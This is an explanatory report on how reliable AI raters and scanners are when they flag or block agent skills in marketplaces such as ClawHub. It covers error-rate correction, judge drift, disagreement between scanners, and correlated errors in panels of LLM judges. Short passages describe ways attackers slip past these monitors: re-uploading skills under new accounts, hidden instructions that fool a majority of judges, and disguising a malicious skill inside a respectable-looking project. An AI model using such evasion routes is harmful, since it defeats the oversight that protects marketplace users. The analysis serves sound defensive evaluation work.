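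Zhang and colleagues had two people independently look for defects in 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two reviewers agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61, but one found defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine. Most of the disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

Mistakes like these make a rater look worse than it is. Suppose the reviewers in the example marked some harmful skills in the test set as harmless, and the rater correctly flagged them. The test would count those flags as false alarms. If the rater's real specificity was 97% instead of 95%, the corrected true rate would be 6.1%, and about 52 of the 80 flags would be right instead of 32. A small error in the trusted answers can therefore change whether most of a marketplace's flags are counted as right or wrong.

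Human disagreement can also provide a realistic standard for the rater. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company's judge that must score no more than two standard deviations below the average human reviewer, both measured against the reviewers' majority verdict. However, the more the reviewers disagree, the easier this standard is to meet. For a rater that triggers blocks, it would be better to have reviewers discuss disputed cases and to report the rater's error rates with and without the cases they can't settle.

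### When the test cases differ from those in use

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the base rate of harmful cases differs between the test set and the marketplace. This is useful because a test set needs plenty of harmful cases, while a marketplace hopefully has few. But the correction requires the rater's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in both settings, which is often not the case.

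Specificity depends on which harmless cases the rater sees. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector that wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. When 2% of all sessions were attacks, 12% of the sessions it flagged were attacks if the harmless ones were all ordinary, and 4% if they were all difficult. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless sessions on the AgentDojo benchmark and 31% on AgentDrift.

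New tools can cause even larger changes. When the researchers hid the names of all the tools the simple detector had learned about, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%. Randomly hiding tool information during training kept a different detector's rate between 5% and 7%. Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo. One of them had almost perfect results on AgentDrift, but it had learned to recognise traces of how the benchmark's creators generated the data. For instance, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training sessions and 5% of the attacked ones. A marketplace should therefore test its rater on skills newer than those its developers used to build it.

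A rater's error rates can also depend on which model it is rating. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges mark answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and compared the marks with an answer key. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the judge Mistral Large scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points lower, with a confidence interval that excluded the true difference.

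The correction failed because the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the divisor in the Rogan-Gladen formula, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A value of 0 means the judge does no better than chance, and dividing by a number close to 0 magnifies every other error. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the false confidence, but the interval, from 64 points lower to 53 points higher, was too wide to compare the models.

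In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores came out above 100% because the error rates came from a harder mix of cases than the scores did. Often, a mismatch like this produces no impossible score to reveal it. A larger test would give a narrower interval, but as *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out, that interval would still depend on the assumption that the test cases resemble the ones in use.

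### When the rater or the rated systems change

A test result describes the rater on the day of the test. Suppose the provider updates the model behind the example's rater, and the rater's false positive rate rises from 5% to 8%. The rater would now flag about 109 of the same 1,000 skills. A marketplace that used the old error rates would calculate that 7.4% of the skills were harmful, and would think that the share of harmful skills had almost doubled when only its rater had changed.

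Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, offers a way to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the products it rates. Before monitoring begins, people label a fixed set of cases, called *anchors*. The current judge then scores anchors again at regular intervals, and a statistical test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed. New products can't affect the anchors, so a real change in the gap must come from the judge.

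Li tested this method on scores for chatbot answers by silently replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the products. When Li made the judge's prompt stricter, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Li's test allows for continuous checking. The usual practice is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new score, which raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed, because each repetition is another chance of a fluke.

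Anchors can't show whether the rater handles new kinds of cases well. *PromptOps* (2026) uses *judge drift* to mean a loss of agreement with people, which can happen even when the judge stays the same, for example because user behavior or the policy changes. Detecting this requires new human labels. The company in the *Lifecycle* paper has people review about 300 new cases a week, with extra cases from newer items. A marketplace needs both anchors and new human labels, and it should refresh its anchors occasionally in case they leak into a new model's training data.

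### Which labels are wrong

None of these methods can show which individual labels are wrong. They estimate that about 48 of the example's 80 flags are false alarms, so each flag has the same estimated 60% chance of being wrong. A developer could fairly argue that any given flag is probably wrong, which is a good reason to review the skill again but doesn't show that it is harmless.

Checking all 80 flagged skills by hand is realistic and would show the rater's precision directly, without any correction. The six harmful skills it missed are much harder to find because they are among the 920 it cleared. A random sample of 100 cleared skills would contain, on average, fewer than one of them. A marketplace that reviews only flagged skills can therefore measure the rater's precision but not its sensitivity.

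For individual labels, evidence that a program can verify is more useful than a corrected rate. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, using a judge that flags too many violations. Its main results are the violations that a program can confirm and an uncorrected estimate that also includes the judge's flags. The corrected rate is only an extra check.

### What a rater should publish

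Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review which found that only 16% of 445 articles about AI benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, stating whether different models share the same correction, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor.

Every version of a rater that labels other AI systems should come with a short published record. The record below uses invented figures for the example rater, whose test included 1,000 harmless skills.

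| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rater version | Exact model, prompt, settings and edition of the criteria |
| Test date | 1 October 2026, repeated after any change to the rater |
| Test set | 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless skills, all newer than the rater |
| Trusted answers | Two independent reviewers, with a third for disputes; kappa before discussion |
| Sensitivity | 85 of 100 caught (95% interval 77–91%) |
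| Specificity | 950 of 1,000 cleared (95% interval 93.5–96.2%) |
| Specificity by class | Security tools: 77 of 100 cleared; other skills: 873 of 900 cleared |
| Precision | 15% if 1% of skills are harmful, 40% if 3.75% are, 65% if 10% are |
| Failures | Number of skills for which the rater gave no readable verdict |

False positive rates by class are especially important for developers. In this record, the rate is 5% overall, but 23% for security tools and 3% for everything else. Security tools make up a tenth of the harmless skills but receive almost half of the wrong flags. A marketplace that knew this could send flagged security tools to a person for review and let the rater handle the rest.

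Publishing sensitivity by class is riskier, because an attacker could choose the class in which the rater misses the most. A rater could reasonably share those figures only with relying parties and independent auditors. False positive rates are much less useful to attackers, so there is little reason to withhold them from the developers whose skills the rater labels.

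## Three labels and automatic blocking in the ClawHub skill marketplace

ClawHub is the best-documented marketplace in which AI labels lead directly to blocking. OpenClaw has described how its pipeline works and released a large set of its verdicts. Outside researchers have also tested several of the scanners that skill marketplaces use.

### From upload to block

In the version that OpenClaw launched in February 2026, ClawHub first packed a new skill's files into a ZIP archive with a small file containing the publisher's details and the version history. It then calculated the archive's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the archive changes. ClawHub used the same compression and timestamps every time so that two archives of the same skill would have the same hash.

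Next, ClawHub looked up the hash in VirusTotal's database. If Code Insight had already analysed an identical archive, VirusTotal returned the stored verdict immediately. If not, ClawHub uploaded the whole archive and Code Insight, running on Gemini, analysed it. Code Insight started with SKILL.md, the file that contains a skill's instructions, then analysed any scripts and other files that SKILL.md referred to.

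Depending on the verdict, ClawHub then automatically approved the skill, added a warning or blocked it, with no human check first.

Stored verdicts are of limited use against an attacker who keeps opening new accounts, because the archive includes the publisher's details. The same skill from a new account has a new hash, so Code Insight has to recognise the malware again. Attackers also publish in bulk. By early February, VirusTotal had analysed 314 skills from one user, hightower6eu, which looked legitimate but delivered malware. A scanner that caught 95% of them would still let about 16 through.

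ClawHub rescans skills daily to catch any that become dangerous later, for example when an attacker replaces a program that a skill downloads. But replacing that program doesn't change the skill's hash, so a simple lookup would return the old verdict. OpenClaw's announcement doesn't specify whether Code Insight reads the skill again.

If it does, harmless skills face a new risk of error every day. Suppose each scan has a 0.1% chance of labelling a given harmless skill malicious. If the scans were independent, the skill's chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a year would be 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 31%. Repeated scans of the same files tend to give the same answer, so the real figure would be lower, but a marketplace that rescans daily needs a much lower error rate per scan than one that scans once.

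### What has changed since February

ClawHub's own LLM review, ClawScan, ran alongside Code Insight from early on. It comments on five aspects of a skill: its purpose, its instructions, how it installs, which passwords or keys it requests, and whether it gains lasting privileges. In March, ClawHub showed a "suspicious" verdict from gpt-5-mini on a skill named Claw Secure Auditor. The skill claimed to check other skills with VirusTotal and a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for running untrusted code. Its documentation asked for a VirusTotal key, but its code used neither VirusTotal nor a sandbox and always marked the skill itself as safe. gpt-5-mini accepted the installation method and privileges but objected to the other three aspects. Each objection referred to something in the files, so the developer could respond to it.

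OpenClaw made a bigger change in June, when it added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA (Mitchell, 2026, *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks*). SkillSpector uses fixed rules and an LLM's reading of the skill to look for risks that malware scanners miss, such as hidden instructions and excessive permissions. According to OpenClaw, new versions now had to go through the checks before publication. An agent based on OpenAI's Codex and running GPT-5.5 gave the final verdict. It considered the results from SkillSpector, VirusTotal and *static analysis*, which searches the files for dangerous patterns without running them, as well as the skill's origin and moderation history.

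By mid-June, ClawHub's *Security Audits*, a guide for users, listed six statuses: Pass, Review, Warn, Malicious, Pending and Error. "Review" and "Warn" split the old "suspicious" label by seriousness, while "Pending" and "Error" separate skills without a finished scan from those with a bad result. Each skill also gets a risk level, which describes how much power it has when used as intended. For example, a tool that publishes posts from the user's account can have a medium risk level without any sign of malice.

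By September, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent. A.I.G could not inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejected every skill that contained one until Tencent supplied a fix. The scheme had begun with VirusTotal's AI verdicts, but by late November *Security Audits* no longer listed VirusTotal and gave no reason for the change.

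ClawScan gives the final verdict, and neither SkillSpector nor A.I.G can block a skill by itself. Blocking therefore still depends on one AI rater, as it did in February, although that rater now has more evidence.

Automatic action can also extend to a publisher's whole account. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes daily checks for signs that a publisher is abusing the marketplace. If the signs reach a threshold, ClawHub can send an automatic warning, and if they remain after a deadline, it may act against the account automatically. ClawHub excludes less certain signs from this process.

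### How little the scanners overlap

*ClawHub Security Signals* compares the three scanners in the June pipeline on 67,453 skills as they stood on 31 May. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and static analysis 6.6%. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and 1.3% by all three.

The overlap in the table is the number of skills that both scanners flagged, divided by the number that at least one flagged. The highest possible overlap, given how many skills each scanner flagged, is the overlap if the scanner that flagged more had flagged every skill the other did.

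| Scanners | Flagged by both | Overlap | Highest possible overlap | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 10.4% | 13.5% | 0.082 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 9.4% | 15.9% | 0.045 |
| VirusTotal and static analysis | 586 | 6.5% | 84.9% | 0.054 |

All three kappas show agreement barely better than chance. But the low overlaps with SkillSpector make agreement look worse than it is, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the other two scanners. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, yet their overlap is only 10.4%. SkillSpector also produced 91% of the flags that came from a single scanner. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is harder to explain, because they flagged similar numbers of skills and could have overlapped almost completely, but hardly did.

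Employees of OpenClaw and NVIDIA wrote the paper, OpenClaw published it on its own website, and NVIDIA makes one of the scanners. These ties are a reason for caution about the paper's view that the disagreement doesn't reflect badly on any of the scanners. They don't cast much doubt on the counts, since the data are public and anyone can repeat them.

The next table shows how the scanners' flags relate to ClawScan's final verdicts. GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of these verdicts, and the dataset contains no human labels to check them against.

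| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged a third of the clean skills but only 14 of the 206 malicious ones. The researchers say this is because malware is usually in a skill's program files, while SkillSpector mainly assesses the skill's instructions and permissions. They also count a missing scan as no flag, so SkillSpector may not have scanned some of the other 192 malicious skills.

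VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills, but few of the skills it flagged received a malicious verdict. ClawScan labelled 150 of the 5,225 flagged skills malicious, 3,228 suspicious and 1,847 clean. Because ClawScan sees the scanners' results before it assigns a label, its agreement with VirusTotal does not independently confirm that VirusTotal was right.

For 50 of the malicious skills, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan relied on other information, such as the skill's origin and moderation history. The malicious label also covers more than malware. One skill with this label controls a web browser and openly promotes ways to get around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. It might not harm the person who installs it, but a marketplace can reasonably refuse to distribute it. A user who sees "malicious" cannot tell whether the skill would steal their passwords or help them abuse someone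 else's website.

Some malicious skills get past the whole pipeline. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, found five unblocked ones on ClawHub in an analysis that ran from February to May 2026. Five examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Checking the scanners against people

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, September 2026) is an independent study of ClawHub with human labels. On 22 June, Xiong and Zhang collected all 65,175 public listings, of which 61,990 had usable results from all three scanners (VirusTotal, static analysis and an LLM scanner). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these listings, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the listings they all covered.

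Most flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The LLM scanner labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and one "malicious", while VirusTotal labeled 4,643 "suspicious" and 210 "malicious". ClawHub may have hidden some malicious skills before the researchers collected the listings, which would reduce both "malicious" counts. Even so, the LLM scanner in practice used only two of its three labels, and it marked more than a third of the public listings "suspicious". A warning on that many skills does little to help users choose between them, and many users will probably learn to ignore it.

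To check the scanners, Xiong and Zhang needed skills whose files they could match exactly to the version the scanners had labelled. Only 276 qualified. They selected 180 of these, including at least one for every combination of scanner flags. Two people, with five and seven years of experience in software security, labelled the skills independently without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 skills had a definite problem that warranted human review. This category is much broader than malware and includes, for example, privacy problems.

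The table gives each scanner's results, weighted to represent all 276 skills, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 67% (56–78%) | 61% (53–70%) | 81% (76–87%) |
| Static analysis | 75% (57–92%) | 22% (17–27%) | 95% (92–99%) |
| VirusTotal | 51% (39–63%) | 25% (19–31%) | 85% (81–88%) |

The LLM scanner found the most problems, but it missed almost two in five and flagged nearly a fifth of the skills that were fine. Static analysis raised few false alarms but missed nearly four in five problems. The reviewers found a problem in about 24% of the skills that none of the scanners flagged.

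These precision figures would be far lower if only malware counted as a correct flag. The published rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills warranted review, so VirusTotal's 51% precision is only modestly better than the roughly 39% a scanner would get by flagging skills at random. That comparison is somewhat unfair to VirusTotal, because its antivirus engines scan for malware, while the reviewers were looking for any serious concern.

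The sample also includes only skills that had stayed on the marketplace unchanged for three months, because a skill's latest version had to match an archive from 20 March. These 276 skills may differ considerably from the new uploads that a scanner checks each day.

### Reading the surrounding project

The project a skill belongs to, like the skill's declared purpose, can explain behaviour that looks suspicious in isolation. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this information changes which skills look suspicious.

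One study found that, in the spring, VirusTotal results on ClawHub flagged 36% of the scanned skills and OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 42%. VirusTotal's rate had fallen to below 8% by the end of May, when *ClawHub Security Signals* took its snapshot. The most likely reason is that the later figure reflects antivirus engines instead of Code Insight's verdicts, though the marketplace had also roughly quadrupled in size. Either way, "flagged by VirusTotal" seems to have meant different things in the two studies.

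ClawHub hosts skills without their repositories, so the researchers could not read the surrounding projects there. They turned to Skills.sh, a marketplace that mostly links to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. At least one scanner flagged 12,004 of the 62,219 skills they examined there, or 19.29%. They also compared five scanners on 27,111 Skills.sh skills. Of the 8,402 that at least one scanner flagged, 72% had a flag from only one scanner, and 33 had flags from all five.

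The problem looks worse when counted by repository. Almost 46% of repositories on Skills.sh contained at least one flagged skill, as did 61% of those with over 1,000 installs. Repositories with many skills have more chances of a false alarm, so a marketplace that blocked a whole repository over one flag would block many of its most popular projects.

The researchers used a different, stricter set of skills to check the surrounding projects. They drew a random sample of skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis rated high-risk, and were able to download the repositories for 2,887 of them. An LLM then compared each skill with parts of its project's documentation and code. Only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

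This suggests that many of the flags were false alarms, but not that 99.48% were. In the 15 remaining cases, the skill fit its project but the project itself looked suspicious. An attacker could therefore escape the count by copying a respectable project and adding one malicious skill. The LLM was also given at most three code files per project, and only about the first 100 lines of each. Two researchers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and found them all benign. But if 15% of the flagged repositories were malicious, a random sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty.

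The check is still worth doing because it is cheap. It cost about one cent per skill, or a fifth of that when it reused earlier computation. A marketplace could use it to decide which flagged skills a person should look at first. Automatically clearing a skill because its repository looks respectable would be a mistake, since attackers would then have a good reason to make their repositories look that way.

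### False alarms when malicious skills are rare

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (November 2026) tested scanners on 80 skills already labeled malicious and 60 already labeled benign. They had not used these skills to choose the scanners' settings. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones.

In this default version, Cisco's scanner uses fixed rules and no LLM. The researchers also tested it with its optional LLM analysis, using Qwen3 8B, a small model. With the LLM, the scanner caught five fewer malicious skills and flagged seven more benign ones. A stronger model might have done better, but adding an AI rater doesn't always make a scanner more accurate.

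The researchers' own system also has Claude Opus 4.8 run each skill in a sandbox for up to five minutes, while the system records files, network traffic and commands. Claude skips dangerous actions and records what it refused to do. Larger Qwen models then assess these records together with the skill's text and the static analysis results.

The table shows how the system performed with different kinds of evidence. The last column applies the formula from the previous section to a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious.

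| Scanner | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | Precision if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, default | 73 | 33 | 1.6% |
| Cisco with LLM | 68 | 40 | 1.3% |
| New system, skill text only | 54 | 21 | 1.9% |
| New system, text and static analysis | 28 | 3 | 6.6% |
| New system, text and sandbox | 63 | 5 | 8.7% |
| New system, all evidence | 68 | 5 | 9.3% |

For Cisco's default scanner, the calculation is (0.9125 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9125 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.99) = 1.6%. Among 1,000 skills, the scanner would correctly flag about nine and wrongly flag about 545. Blocking every skill it flags would remove more than half of the harmless skills in the marketplace.

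Cisco's result depends on the researchers' strict rule of counting a skill as malicious if the scanner raised even one alert. A marketplace could require more alerts, but it would probably miss many malicious skills, since the median number of alerts was one for both groups. Some of the benign labels may also be wrong, because two-thirds of the benign skills in the full collection came from a public list that nobody had independently checked for security. However, precision could get near 10% only if most of the 33 flagged skills were malicious.

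Running the skill made the biggest difference. With only the text, the new system caught 54 malicious skills and flagged 21 benign ones. With the sandbox record added, it caught 63 malicious skills and flagged five benign ones. This supports checking a judge's flags by running the code, although the system takes far more resources than reading a file. Even with all the evidence, about nine in ten of its flags would be wrong in a marketplace where 1% of skills are malicious. The test is also too small to estimate this share precisely, since five false alarms among 60 benign skills are consistent with a false positive rate from about 3% to 18%.

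Nobody knows whether 1% is the true share of malicious skills on ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* cites an early audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or 12%. By the end of May, ClawScan had labeled only 0.3% of the public skills malicious, but ClawHub had removed others and ClawScan must have missed some. Cisco's default scanner would have a precision of about 18% if 12% of skills were malicious, and 0.5% if 0.3% were.

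### Unreliable scanners or different questions

OpenClaw believes that the scanners disagree because they look for different things. VirusTotal looks for known malware, static analysis for dangerous code, and SkillSpector for ways in which an agent could misuse its powers. In one of the paper's examples, a skill copies meeting notes to the user's computer with the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but ClawScan labelled it clean. Both can be right, because the skill has access to private meetings and is open about what it does with them. A Roku television controller by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer showed no sign of malice, but it reasonably got a suspicious label because it could also receive commands through the messaging service Telegram and did not clearly disclose this.

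Different purposes don't explain all of the disagreement, though. VirusTotal and static analysis both examine the files that come with a skill, yet they overlap less than any other pair. The comparison with human reviewers also suggests this. If each scanner covered a different kind of problem, using all three should catch many more problems than using the best one. But Xiong and Zhang's rates imply that at least one scanner flagged about 65% of the skills that warranted review, against 61% for the LLM scanner alone. If the three had missed skills independently, the combined figure would have been about 77%. Adding the other two scanners therefore caught very few additional skills, while the share of acceptable skills without any flag fell from 81% to about 69%.

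This evidence comes from a small sample and one broad question. It cannot show whether VirusTotal is good at finding malware, which may be rare among skills that have stayed on the marketplace for months. In a better test, people would answer separate questions about each skill, such as whether it contains malware, has more access than it needs, or is described honestly. Researchers could then compare each scanner's results with people's answers about the problem it is meant to detect. OpenClaw and NVIDIA's researchers propose something similar for a later edition of their dataset.

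ClawHub's decision to treat SkillSpector's findings as advice makes sense under either explanation. If SkillSpector is unreliable, its flags shouldn't block anything. If it reliably measures how much power a skill has, its flags can justify a warning about permissions but are not evidence of malice.

The malicious verdict needs the most checking because only it blocks a skill. Without human labels, an outsider can't tell how many of the 206 malicious verdicts were right, but at 15 minutes per skill, one reviewer could check them all in under seven working days.

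## Combining the ratings of many AI raters

A marketplace that doubts its AI rater can combine the ratings of several. It can choose a panel of raters itself, or let anyone submit ratings and average them. Both methods work only if the raters are reasonably independent. Raters on a panel often make the same mistakes, and in an open system one party can pose as hundreds of raters.

### What a majority vote adds

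The example rater used earlier to explain error rates catches 85% of harmful skills and clears 95% of harmless ones. When 3.75% of skills are harmful, only 40% of its flags are right. Suppose a marketplace uses three such raters and flags a skill only if at least two of them do. If the raters err independently, the chance that the panel flags a harmless skill is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The panel also catches 94% of harmful skills. Out of 1,000 skills it correctly flags about 35 and wrongly flags about 7, so its precision is 83%. More generally, the French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that if voters are right more often than not and err independently, adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

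Now suppose that on 40% of skills the three raters always give the same verdict, right or wrong, and err independently on the rest. Each rater is as accurate as before, but the panel now wrongly flags 2.4% of harmless skills, and its precision falls to 59%. Requiring all three to agree wouldn't raise precision, which would be 58%, because all three raters share most of the wrong flags.

### How many raters a panel is worth

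In that example, the errors of any two raters have a correlation of 0.4. If every pair of judges has the same correlation *r*, and each judge's errors have variance σ², the variance of the average error across *n* judges is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)r] ÷ n

For independent judges it would be σ² ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)r]

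Nine judges with a correlation of 0.4 are equivalent to about two independent judges, since 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.4) is about 2.1. Adding more judges can't raise this effective number above 2.5, which is 1 divided by the correlation.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much the errors of nine models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, overlapped. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right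 91% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because nobody knows which judge is best until people have supplied the answers. The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. The nine judges averaged about 67.5% on the first set, so a marketplace that had to pick one without those answers would usually have done better with the panel.

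### Accurate judges with the same blind spots

Using more accurate models doesn't necessarily make a panel's errors more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of 400 comparisons, but the correlation of their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three together provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had already found that among more than 350 models, the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

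*SynthAVE* (2026) adds a panel of 21 judges that checked labels for products in online shops.

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five small models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*, models and prompts in 21 combinations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

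A panel with a low effective number can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were together more accurate than any one of them. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges' median score didn't reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of the seven sets of scoring tasks.

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better verdicts either. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five small ones, the effective number was 3.8, but the majority was right on 91.5% of comparisons, against 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was right more often, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A marketplace therefore has to test the finished panel against trusted labels, just as it would test a single rater.

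Choosing judges from different developers is sensible, partly because it dilutes any bias one judge has towards related models. It is less clear how much this reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different developers.

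The average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that when a small group of judges shares an extra set of errors, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. In a marketplace that uses three judges, an attacker can win the vote with a hidden instruction that fools two of them.

Counting each judge's vote separately can make weak evidence look statistically strong. Ten judges who each compare the same 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes, but still only cover 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of the samples they drew, the difference between two systems was significant when they counted every vote separately but not when they counted each pair once. A vendor that advertises thousands of AI verdicts should say how many systems those verdicts cover.

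### Eight AI reviewers of research papers

The most detailed comparison of AI and human panels, *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), concerns research papers rather than AI systems. It used eight models from different families to review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. One model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Their combined reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

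*When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when the models read one another's reviews, their scores moved closer together but not closer to the human scores. In a separate test, nine AI decision-makers unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions after reading AI reviews, and on 5.8% after reading human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the scores.

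Using human reviews as the standard favors human reviewers. The main count of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they noticed, and conferences also make mistakes. We also can't use the figures to estimate how many people a panel of skill scanners would match. The finding about discussion is easier to apply to skill scanners. It suggests that each rater should record its verdict before seeing any other, which ClawHub's final rater doesn't do.

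Agreement on a middle label deserves particular suspicion. Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* describes an experiment in which researchers in St Petersburg had AI models label 108 health claims true, false or disputed. The three strongest models agreed on 90 claims, but medical experts disagreed with 28 of those labels. In 26 of the 28 cases, the models had answered "disputed" where the experts had a definite answer. A panel of skill scanners could similarly agree on "suspicious" because each one defaults to the middle label when it is uncertain.

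### Voting, pooling and checking

A majority vote discards any problem that only one rater notices, whereas pooling acts on every rater's findings. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. But pooling also collects every rater's false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. Flagging every skill that any of the three independent raters in the earlier example judged harmful would catch nearly all the harmful ones, but it would also flag 14% of the harmless ones and reduce precision to 21%.

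GitHub has tried both approaches on ordinary code, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). Its cheapest service has four AI reviewers vote and caught an estimated 57% of problems. The middle service uses three reviewers and another AI that checks their findings. It caught 61%, and 75% of its comments pointed to real problems, the highest share of the three services. The most thorough service, with eight reviewers and a checker, caught 67%. These are GitHub's own figures for a product it sells.

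The checker can open files that the reviewers weren't asked about. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app might crash if a product was missing, and the checker found another file that already dealt with missing products. The checker corrected the mistake because it had new evidence, which another vote on the same file wouldn't have supplied. But reviews with a checker are expensive. The median review cost $0.19 with voting, $1.18 with three reviewers and a checker, and $7.90 with eight reviewers and a checker. At those prices, reviewing ClawHub's 67,453 skills once would cost about $13,000, $80,000 or $530,000, respectively.

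A marketplace can save money by using the raters' pooled flags to choose which skills get the expensive check. It also needs to check some approved skills, because raters with the same blind spot can all label a harmful skill "benign". *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to factual claims. When a panel accepts a claim where shared errors are likely, the system checks the claim separately against evidence. The equivalent for a skill would be running it in a sandbox.

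### ERC-8004, a registry that anyone can write to

ERC-8004, a blockchain standard for agent identities and feedback, went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. It consists of three public registries, each a program on the blockchain that anyone can use. Nobody knows how many raters it has, whereas the owner of a panel knows how many raters are on it.

The *identity registry* gives an agent a number and a link to a file describing what the agent does and how to reach it. The owner holds the identity as a transferable token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's number along with its ratings. The *reputation registry* stores feedback. The *validation registry* is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by a validator that repeats the task and has money at stake. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working validation registry on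 the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026.

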